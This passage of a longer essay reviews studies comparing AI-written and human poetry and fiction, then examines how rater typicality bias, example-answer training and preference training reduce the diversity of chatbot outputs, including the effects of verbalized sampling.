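### ChatGPT against ten famous poets

The best-known experiment is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024). It used ChatGPT 3.5, which was an old model even then. Porter and Machery asked it for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it wrote for each. They also chose five real poems by each poet, avoiding the most popular ones.

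First, 1,634 people each read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems that people least often judged to be human-written were all by human poets.

Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT, on seven-point scales. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each of them scored higher than every human poem. Their lead was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, but only 0.06 for originality, so greater originality doesn't explain why people preferred them.

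Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. ChatGPT's imitation of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, whereas T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" makes fun of a now-defunct newspaper and mentions a 17th-century French moralist. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Porter and Machery suggest that people expected to like human poems more, and so took enjoying a poem as a sign that a human had written it.

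The AI poems were conventional. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) examined all 50 and excluded one that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, all but two use a simple alternating beat, and 42 consist of four-line stanzas. All five Eliot imitations contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Davis found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase, and objected to the word "indistinguishable" in the original study's title. A simple rule based on rhymes and stanzas separates the AI poems from the human ones with about 88% accuracy, so people who had seen a few examples of each would probably have done well.

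### Were the real poems a fair choice?

Davis accepts that simplicity explains the ratings but thinks the choice of poets helped ChatGPT. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and Davis suspects that Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which may explain some of the complaints that a poem made no sense. Leaving out the poets' most popular work made sense when readers had to guess whether a poem was human or AI, but it also put the human poets at a disadvantage in the ratings. However, the researchers did not select ChatGPT's best attempts either.

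Jen Benka, a former president of the Academy of American Poets, raised other objections in Literary Hub. She doubts the reliability of the website that supplied the poems and thinks rhyme may have swayed the ratings. Every line rhymes in 89% of the AI poems and 40% of the human ones, so people may have been rewarding rhyme rather than simplicity. She also rejects the assumption that poems by humans are difficult and need careful study, calling it a stereotype that scares readers away.

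These objections don't refute the preference itself, but they make its cause uncertain. Researchers would need to include simple, rhyming verse by humans to find out whether people like that kind of verse whoever writes it.

The readers are another possible weakness, since 90% of those in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. But the more experienced among them were no better at guessing authorship, and newer studies with better-read judges found much the same. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates thought that 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems were by humans. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry were right in 144 of 320 judgments, or 45%. Neither result shows which poems the judges liked, and readers who can't tell who wrote a poem may still have firm views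 about it.

### Guessing first, choosing second

The newsletter writer Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, suggests that Porter and Machery have the order wrong, and that readers first guess which text is human, often mistakenly, and then prefer it because they want to prefer human work. Haverals and Martin (2025) found a bias toward human authors in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. They showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped, and people favored whatever they believed was human. Porter and Machery's readers also rated a poem's quality about 0.8 points lower when they believed that AI had written it.

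Still, Read's theory can't explain most of the preference for ChatGPT's poems. Porter and Machery told one group that all ten poems were by humans and another that all ten were by AI, so only the third group had reason to guess. The AI poems led by an average of one point on a seven-point scale across all three groups. If the groups were about the same size and the preference came entirely from guessing, the third group would have had to rate the AI poems about three points higher.

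Read's theory may apply better to a March 2026 New York Times quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages of prose by humans and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. FlowingData (2026) points out that the passages were short and standalone, so the quiz didn't test whether a writer could keep a longer piece coherent.

### Trained writers and general readers

The novelist Vauhini Vara describes ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", which covers at least two of the meanings of "bland". Professional writers tend to agree. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists two earlier studies in which ordinary readers favored AI writing and two in which literary experts favored human writing. But the experts compared AI with professional writers, while one of the two groups of ordinary readers compared it with average writers, so some of the disagreement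 may come from the texts they were given.

Marco and colleagues modeled the choices of 101 readers of short stories and synopses to look for differences in taste. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its themes and how its mood changes.

A larger experiment gave lay and expert readers the same texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 samples of each author's work. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o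 (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
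| Writing quality, AI fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 80% |

Lay readers and trained writers differed by about 30 percentage points in their judgments of writing quality before the AI was fine-tuned, and by 12 points afterward. Trained writers went from clearly preferring the human passages to preferring the AI ones. The figures for AI with instructions only are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

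Trained writers seem to have liked the fine-tuned model's passages better partly because they lacked the usual AI mannerisms. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were less likely to choose a passage the more likely the program rated it to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers were no less likely to choose passages the program rated as likely AI-written.

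The table suggests that general readers don't want clichés, since they too chose AI more often once fine-tuning had removed many of its mannerisms. They had tolerated the standard chatbot style without preferring it to everything else. Chatbots ought to excel at side-by-side tests, Read remarks, because companies train them on such comparisons. Yet both groups chose AI more often after it was fine-tuned on novels. Readers never compared the standard and fine-tuned passages directly, and the fine-tuned passages covered fewer authors, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

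Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the majority verdicts of the trained writers, in groups of three, and the judgments of 131 lay readers, in panels of five. When the AI had only instructions, the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the lay readers in 44.0%. This gap of 38.7 points fell to 6.7 after the AI was fine-tuned.

The experts seem more decisive here partly because their choices are counted by majority vote. If each of three judges independently chooses the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

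Lay readers often said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was "easier to follow". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what the images added. But one expert later admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one. Reading many short passages in a row may lead even trained writers to choose the kind of writing that critics of preference tests call bland.

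The experts may also have favored the human passages because they came from the same kind of writing program as the people who wrote them. And readers can't judge much about a plot from 450 words. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI fiction differs from human fiction in its narrative choices even when researchers remove differences in surface style. A model that imitates an author's sentences well might therefore still tell a whole story in a recognizably artificial way.

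Models newer than GPT-4o have faults besides caution. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages closely and mark phrases that were original and made sense in context. The odds that a phrase met this standard were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for fiction from The New Yorker, though each model supplied only five passages. GPT-5 wrote of someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is hardly bland, but a judge thought the phrase did not work in its context.

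### Whose taste should count

The case for popular taste is that most poems and stories are for readers who aren't experts. A person who wants a cheerful verse for a birthday card doesn't need Eliot's allusions. Davis thinks the real Whitman poem is incomparably better than ChatGPT's imitation, but says that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". A short post on Marginal Revolution (2024) adds that people's poor taste barely reduces the finding's importance. Experts can also agree with one another because they went to similar schools, and literary fashions change.

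The argument for trusting experts is that a first reading may be a poor guide to a poem's quality. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. The students praised what George Orwell later called "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, and many disliked a sonnet by John Donne. If poems like Donne's give more pleasure on the fifth reading than the first, a test based on one reading will undervalue them. Ad pretests face a similar objection, that they give unusual ads too few viewings. However, none of these studies measured what readers thought after returning to a poem.

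Expert readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had an agreement score for writing quality of 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it. The general readers' scores were 0.08 and 0.12. Some general readers may have judged carelessly, but they may also have had very different tastes, in which case there is no single popular taste for a chatbot to learn.

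Who should judge therefore depends on the job. Experts are better at advising a literary magazine, and ordinary readers are better at saying whether a bedtime story is fun. A company that makes one chatbot for both jobs would do better to keep the two sets of judgments separate than to average them.

### Better stories that were more alike

Neither lay nor expert readers can judge variety from one story at a time. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI help.

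Writers who were offered five ideas produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those of people who worked alone. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. Readers also found the first group's stories more enjoyable and less boring. Writers who scored lower on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little.

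Doshi and Hauser then used software to represent each story's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how closely it resembled the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, stories by writers offered one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher for similarity than unaided stories, and those by writers offered five scored 0.72 points higher. The unaided stories' scores spanned only about eight points, so the increases were roughly a tenth of that range. Writers with access to AI also stayed closer to the AI's ideas.

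Readers rated the stories as more novel even though the stories had become more alike. Both can be true because a reader judges a story's novelty against other stories they know, and can't compare it with hundreds of entries they haven't seen.

A test that scores items separately can even produce higher scores when variety falls. Suppose ten families ask a chatbot for a bedtime story. Nine of the stories score 7 out of 10, and one, about a lighthouse, scores 8, so the average is 7.1. If the chatbot gives all ten families the lighthouse story instead, the average rises to 8, but the other nine stories are lost. A family that wants only one story still benefits. The lack of variety affects people who see many stories, such as a teacher whose whole class asked the same chatbot for help.

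Researchers can also remove signs of repetition before anyone judges the work. *Creating a digital poet* asked readers to judge 18 of 30 poems written by its model, chosen partly to avoid near-duplicates. That was reasonable for a test of whether people could recognize AI poems, but it hid how often the model repeated itself.

Doshi and Hauser call their result a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using AI while readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Keane's complaint about the dancing ads was similar. But writers who had more AI ideas to choose from wrote better stories than those given only one, and their stories were no more alike, so higher quality doesn't always mean less variety.

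The experiment studied people using AI, and it can't show whether preference training made their stories more alike. All the ideas came from one chatbot, and the experiment didn't compare it with a version from before preference training. A single human adviser or a popular handbook of plots might have had the same effect.

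## Whether raters prefer typical text when answers are equally good

ChatGPT's imitation poems were more conventional than the real ones, but they were also easier to understand, so their popularity doesn't show that readers like conventional writing for its own sake. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to test for such a preference by looking for equally good answers in an existing set of ratings. They concluded that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. They also argued that this bias helps cause mode collapse, in which a chatbot gives much the same answer each time even when many would be acceptable. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

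### Why familiar text might win

The idea that raters prefer typical text comes from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like something more as they encounter it more often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites research on advertising and audiovisual material in which each extra exposure raised ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easier to process. People also tend to accept information more readily when it fits what they already think.

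These effects make a typicality bias plausible, but unlike someone who sees the same ad five times, a rater has probably never seen either answer before and can recognize only a familiar kind of wording. Repetition can also put people off, as the goblins did.

### Nearly 7,000 equally correct pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, which tends to be high for common wording. They then assumed that a rater's verdict has two main parts:

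reward = true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability).

The number α is the strength of the bias toward typical text. If it is zero, raters care only about usefulness. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they used ratings collected by the chip company NVIDIA and described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 people in the United States scored answers one at a time, without comparing them, from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Many of the requests were for summaries, rewrites or facts from a long text, so the ratings are mostly evidence about routine office work, not jokes or stories.

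Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score. The answer with the higher average probability per token tended to have the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 in each case. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

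The results are too clear to be due to chance, but the preference is mild. The first two estimates imply that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other wins about 59% of the time, close to the 58% of votes that the wordier answer won on Arena. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* wrongly reported that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer. Even 59% may overstate the bias, because pairs with equal helpfulness scores have no winner and presumably aren't in the sample. Raters may have found many other equally correct answers equally helpful.

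### From a mild bias to the same joke every time

A mild bias could still matter a great deal after training. The preference-training formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). If the reward includes α × log(starting probability), that part becomes the starting probability raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the starting probability already in the formula gives

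(starting probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model produces one coffee joke 60% of the time and another 40%, and the two are equally funny. Their true usefulness then cancels out. If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the split stays at 60–40. If γ is 2, the shares become proportional to 0.36 and 0.16, so the first joke rises to 69%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the first joke rises to 94%.

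The effect is more striking with ten jokes. If the base model tells one 19% of the time and the other nine 9% each, the favorite also ends up at about 94% when γ is 6.7. Unlike the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described, this doesn't require a majority to think the favorite is funnier. When raters have no other reason to choose, they favor the more typical joke, and training amplifies that preference.

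However, a γ of 6.7 is unrealistically high for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the whole answer's log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, a gap of 1 in the sum is a gap of only 0.05 in the average, so the bias per unit of the sum is 0.57 / 20, or about 0.03. At β = 0.1, γ would be about 1.3, and the first joke's share would rise only from 60% to 63%.

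The bias could still do harm. Raters with this bias would barely distinguish between two jokes that a model tells 60% and 40% of the time, because the jokes are almost equally typical per word, but many pairs of answers differ much more. For a pair one standard deviation apart in typicality, the estimated bias adds about 0.35 to the reward of the more typical answer. Training at β = 0.1 would then multiply that answer's odds by more than 30. A reward model might also exaggerate the bias, as it does with hedging. We can conclude from the argument that a typicality bias would reduce variety, but we can't work out by how much from the estimate of α.

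### Typical or just well written?

The bigger problem is that equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally good. In HelpSteer, a correct answer includes all the relevant facts and has no errors, so one of two equally correct summaries can still be much clearer than the other. Wang and colleagues rated clarity and consistency in a separate score, coherence, which had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues did not match the pairs on coherence or adjust for it.

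This matters because a base model's probabilities are also a recognized measure of coherence. Wang and colleagues measured the coherence of their own chatbot's answers by calculating the answers' perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability per token, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure typicality. Lower perplexity means higher probability, so text that scores as more typical also scores as more coherent. The measure is a sensible one for coherence, since a base model can nearly always distinguish a text from a copy with its sentences shuffled.

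All the HelpSteer answers came from the same NVIDIA chatbot, which chose its words partly at random. An improbable answer might therefore be original, but it might also be one that a poor word early on made worse, and raters would be right to mark that kind down.

Length may also contribute. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that the average log-probability per token rises as answers get longer, at least for solutions to reasoning problems. Raters also tend to choose the longer answer, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They could therefore seem to prefer typical text when they actually prefer longer text.

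A later NVIDIA dataset suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's length and its helpfulness, yet Zhang and colleagues found that raters in that dataset preferred the more probable answer 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the base model. But they didn't match those pairs on correctness, which correlated with helpfulness at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. If correct answers also tend to be more probable, that alone could produce the result.

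Researchers could easily improve the original test by adding HelpSteer's existing scores for coherence and verbosity to the calculation and seeing how much of α remains. An even better test would follow Bharadwaj and colleagues' work on vagueness. Researchers would write a more conventional and a less conventional version of the same answer, check that both are equally clear, and ask people to choose between them.

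### Evidence from other raters and models

Zhang and colleagues checked four more datasets with five smaller base models. They took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Preferred answer was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52–56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
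| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 59–62% |

The figures are above 50% in all 20 combinations, but they are weaker evidence than the first test because the answers weren't matched on correctness. The lowest figures are for summaries judged by people, and one of them, 51.6%, is within the margin of error of 50%. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so they can't confirm a human bias.

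The version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to another conference, ICLR, describes the same percentages as measuring each base model's "inherent alignment with human preferences". That would mean the base models are somewhat able to recognize a good answer. The percentages fit this explanation just as well as they fit a rater bias toward familiar text.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent check. The researchers used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models scored more frequent tokens higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive each token was. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, but it doesn't show that people have the same preference. Developers usually build a reward model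 from a language model that has already learned which words are common, so the preference could come from that earlier training rather than from the raters.

AI judges also tend to favor text to which they assign a high probability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines why they favor answers from models in their own family. Judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to answers from their own family and −1.38 to other answers, which makes the first group about twice as probable per token. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated favoritism by 61%. According to the paper, however, a high probability may partly reflect quality by the judge's own standards, an objection that critics could also raise about the HelpSteer test.

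No one seems to have directly replicated the finding with new human raters, and later papers tend to cite it without retesting it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), for example, accepts that raters favor the more probable of equally correct answers. But it also reports that mode collapse isn't inevitable, and that some models give answers that are more varied than the human data they are supposed to match.

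A model can also repeat a stock plot simply because it learned it from training examples, even if raters have no preference for it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse, but it also describes how two researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

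### Asking for several answers at once

Whatever causes mode collapse, users can get around some of it by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to each request, so it helps to ask for something whose most typical reply is varied. In their example, the model always answers a request for a coffee joke with the one about the coffee that got "mugged", but the most typical reply to a request for five coffee jokes is a list of different ones.

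Their method, verbalized sampling, also asks the model to state the probability of each answer. They expected this to recover roughly the spread of answers the base model had learned. When they asked a model directly to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for states with probabilities and averaged ten replies, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

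They then tested the method on creative writing, collecting 30 answers to each request. Like Doshi and Hauser, they used software to compare the texts' meanings. On their diversity scale, 0% means all the texts mean the same thing.

| Diversity score | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
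| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with verbalized sampling as with requests for one answer at a time. In one example, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses at work.

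But a plain list achieved most of this improvement: about two-thirds of it for poems, three-fifths for stories and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. Adding probabilities made more of a difference when human judges rated how much paired texts differed, using a four-point scale. For stories, the plain list raised the average rating only from 2.74 to 2.76, while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that a model may be able to describe a varied set of answers but not produce it one reply at a time. Even when models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of their separate replies were the same.

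The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model to list all the valid answers it could. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the quality scores of all the different answers, divided by the highest possible total for the same number of answers. The table shows the results for 50 answers.

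| Request | Short factual lists, GPT-4o | Short factual lists, Llama 8B | Open-ended requests, GPT-4o | Open-ended requests, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 89.8% | 88.6% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 84.3% | 89.8% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling instructions | 68.6% | 79.2% | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling does no better than a plain list and may do worse. The last row is a little unfair to verbalized sampling, because the original version puts its request in the model's standing instructions. When Liu and colleagues put the plain request there too, it did no better than verbalized sampling in any of the four columns. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and there the probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in three.

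A reward model scored the quality of answers to open-ended requests. It was one of the ten that Christian and colleagues had found to favor frequent tokens, so it might have underrated unusual answers. That bias can't explain the results for factual lists, such as the countries of North America, because Liu and colleagues checked those lists against the complete set of right answers. GPT-4o still did worse on them when it had to give probabilities.

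The success of these methods doesn't confirm that raters caused the repetition. If a model can list five different jokes, its training hasn't removed them, but the model might usually repeat one because of raters' taste, the examples its developers chose or something else in its training.

Asking for a long list can also lower the quality of the answers. When Liu and colleagues picked models at random and collected 50 answers to each request, they got an average of 13.7 different answers by asking for one at a time and 27.8 by asking for a full list. But the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7, and later answers in a list tended to be worse. In another set of requests, listed answers were only about a third as long as those requested one at a time. A list is therefore a good way to get ideas for a bedtime story, but a parent who wants a finished story may do better to pick one idea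 and ask for that story alone.

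## Diversity of answers before and after preference training

Asking a chatbot for a list of answers avoids some repetition but doesn't show why the chatbot repeats itself. Researchers can trace the source of the repetition by comparing a model before and after preference training, but companies rarely publish the intermediate versions, so much of the evidence comes from a few small open models. The results also depend a good deal on which kind of variety the researchers measure.

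### What counts as a different answer

If a chatbot is asked ten times for a story idea and describes a lonely lighthouse keeper in different words each time, its answers are varied in wording but nearly identical in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both kinds of variety. For wording, they counted the distinct words and short phrases in a set of answers. For meaning, they compared every pair of answers with the same kind of software that Doshi and Hauser used on stories, and averaged the differences. They also had a model judge whether the answers contradicted one another, since two answers can be about the same thing and still disagree.

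Another measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same request match. It is calculated by squaring each answer's share and adding the results. A chatbot that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% has a collision probability of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by that gives the effective number of answers, about 1.9. If the split is 98 to 2, the effective number falls to 1.04, although both answers are still possible.

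Researchers can measure variety among a chatbot's replies to the same request, across its replies to different requests, or across different chatbots. A chatbot that begins every reply with the same compliment lacks variety across requests, even if the rest of each reply is original. Testing one chatbot at a time won't reveal whether every company's chatbot draws on the same small stock of ideas.

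### The first comparisons

In a 2024 paper, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. RLHF reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that Kirk's team found no meaningful difference in variety when they tested instruction following. Later papers often cite only the result for summaries.

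In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied how much ideas vary across a population. They had models play 150 people and name, twice per person, the color they associated with each of 199 words. If everyone in a population shares one vague idea of a word's color, two answers from the same person will differ as much as answers from two people. A real person's two answers are usually closer to each other than to another person's, which shows that people have different ideas. In another test, the simulated people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

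None of the ten models matched the variety of real people, and the preference-trained models were generally less varied than the models they were paired with. However, four of the five preference-trained models had learned from AI feedback. The one trained on human feedback, Llama-Chat, was paired with a base model, so the example answers it was also trained on could account for part of the difference.

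### Where the 40 to 79% figure comes from

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* says that after alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, produce a single cluster of meaning. The figure comes from Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu collected ten answers to each of 790 questions from the chatbot Qwen3-14B. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by spelling, and for 79% when Liu used software to group them by meaning. The two percentages therefore come from grouping the same chatbot's answers in different ways and don't describe a range across chatbots.

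The numbers are much lower with other grouping methods or longer answers. On the first 200 questions, comparing spelling put all the answers in one group for 28.5% of questions, while a stricter method that required answers to imply each other did so for 6% to 9%. Liu had also cut the answers off at 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising that limit to 200 tokens lowered the share of questions whose answers formed a single group by spelling from 32% to 8%.

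Giving the same answer every time is often right on this test. Asked ten times what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the chatbot always said that they pass through the body harmlessly. Its answers varied more when it was asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, where a popular misquotation competes with the historical version. Repeating a mistake is harmful because people sometimes ask a question several times to see whether the answer is reliable. When all the answers to a question fall into a single group, comparing them doesn't help people tell whether they are right.

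Qwen3-14B lost variety in training. Its base model's answers fell into a single group for only 1% of the 200 questions. But Liu had no version from between the training stages, so couldn't tell which stage caused the loss, and turned to two other model families to find out.

| | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with a single group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
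| Zephyr: average groups per ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3: questions with a single group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Tulu 3: average groups per ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO, the preference-training method used for Zephyr, drives the collapse, but a rise from three questions to eight is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Zephyr lost as much variety from the example answers as from DPO, measured by the average number of groups. Tulu 3 became slightly more varied in its last stage, which combined DPO with rewards for answers that a computer can check.

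### Example answers can do more damage

Karouzos and colleagues had better material because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks, from math problems to stories, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

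| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety before any preference training. All its example answers came from two AI models, so it learned to write like them. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety until preference training (DPO) removed much of what was left. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the version of Think that had already been trained on its example answers. Training on the broader examples then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

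These results are also weak evidence of what human raters like, because some of Instruct's DPO data came from AI judges and the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could verify. But they show that a narrow set of examples can be enough to make a chatbot repetitive.

This loss of variety is easy to miss because the wording can become more varied while the meaning becomes less so. On story requests, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader might find few repeated phrases in two of its stories but still find the stories very similar.

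### How a 60–40 preference becomes 98–2

Preference training can still reduce variety through the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described, in which a low β exaggerates a majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reward model is perfect, the training formula gives

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (60/40)^(1/β).

A β of 0.1 raises 60/40 to the tenth power, so an even starting split becomes 98–2. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives A.

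| | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

In every cell of the table, the reward model correctly represents the 60–40 split in people's preferences. The distortion comes from how training uses that information, so better raters or more votes wouldn't fix it. Raising β to 1 doesn't fix it either, unless the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B. If the starting model produces B more often, as in the right-hand column, the penalty for moving away from it preserves much of that bias.

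Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that the training maximizes

average reward + entropy.

The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward), which gives a 60–40 split regardless of the starting model. Most strings of words are gibberish, so the method is applied only to text that resembles natural language. In tests, it reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model, OPT-1.3B.

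Matching the raters' split isn't always desirable, though. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question and 40% choose a wrong one, a chatbot should not be wrong 40% of the time. Similarly, a 60–40 split over two jokes doesn't mean that each person wants to hear the less popular joke 40% of the time. Matching the split makes most sense when people disagree for good reasons and the chatbot can't tell whom it is talking to.

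Real training may also stop well short of the formula's result. Zephyr and Tulu 3 were both trained with β set to 0.1, yet neither came close to giving one answer to everything. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI seems to limit the problem by stopping training early. They correctly object that this leaves the target biased, but a chatbot that never reaches that target may still be varied enough.

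### When less variety is an improvement

A model that gives seven different wrong answers to a math problem has more varied answers than one that is always right. On grade-school math problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%, so some loss of variety was inevitable. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among the correct answers alone, to see how much of the loss remained.

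The share that remained was 83% for requests with strict formatting rules, 57% to 64% for math, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. Depending on the task, then, critics can be right that training reduces variety, and defenders can be right that it merely removes errors.

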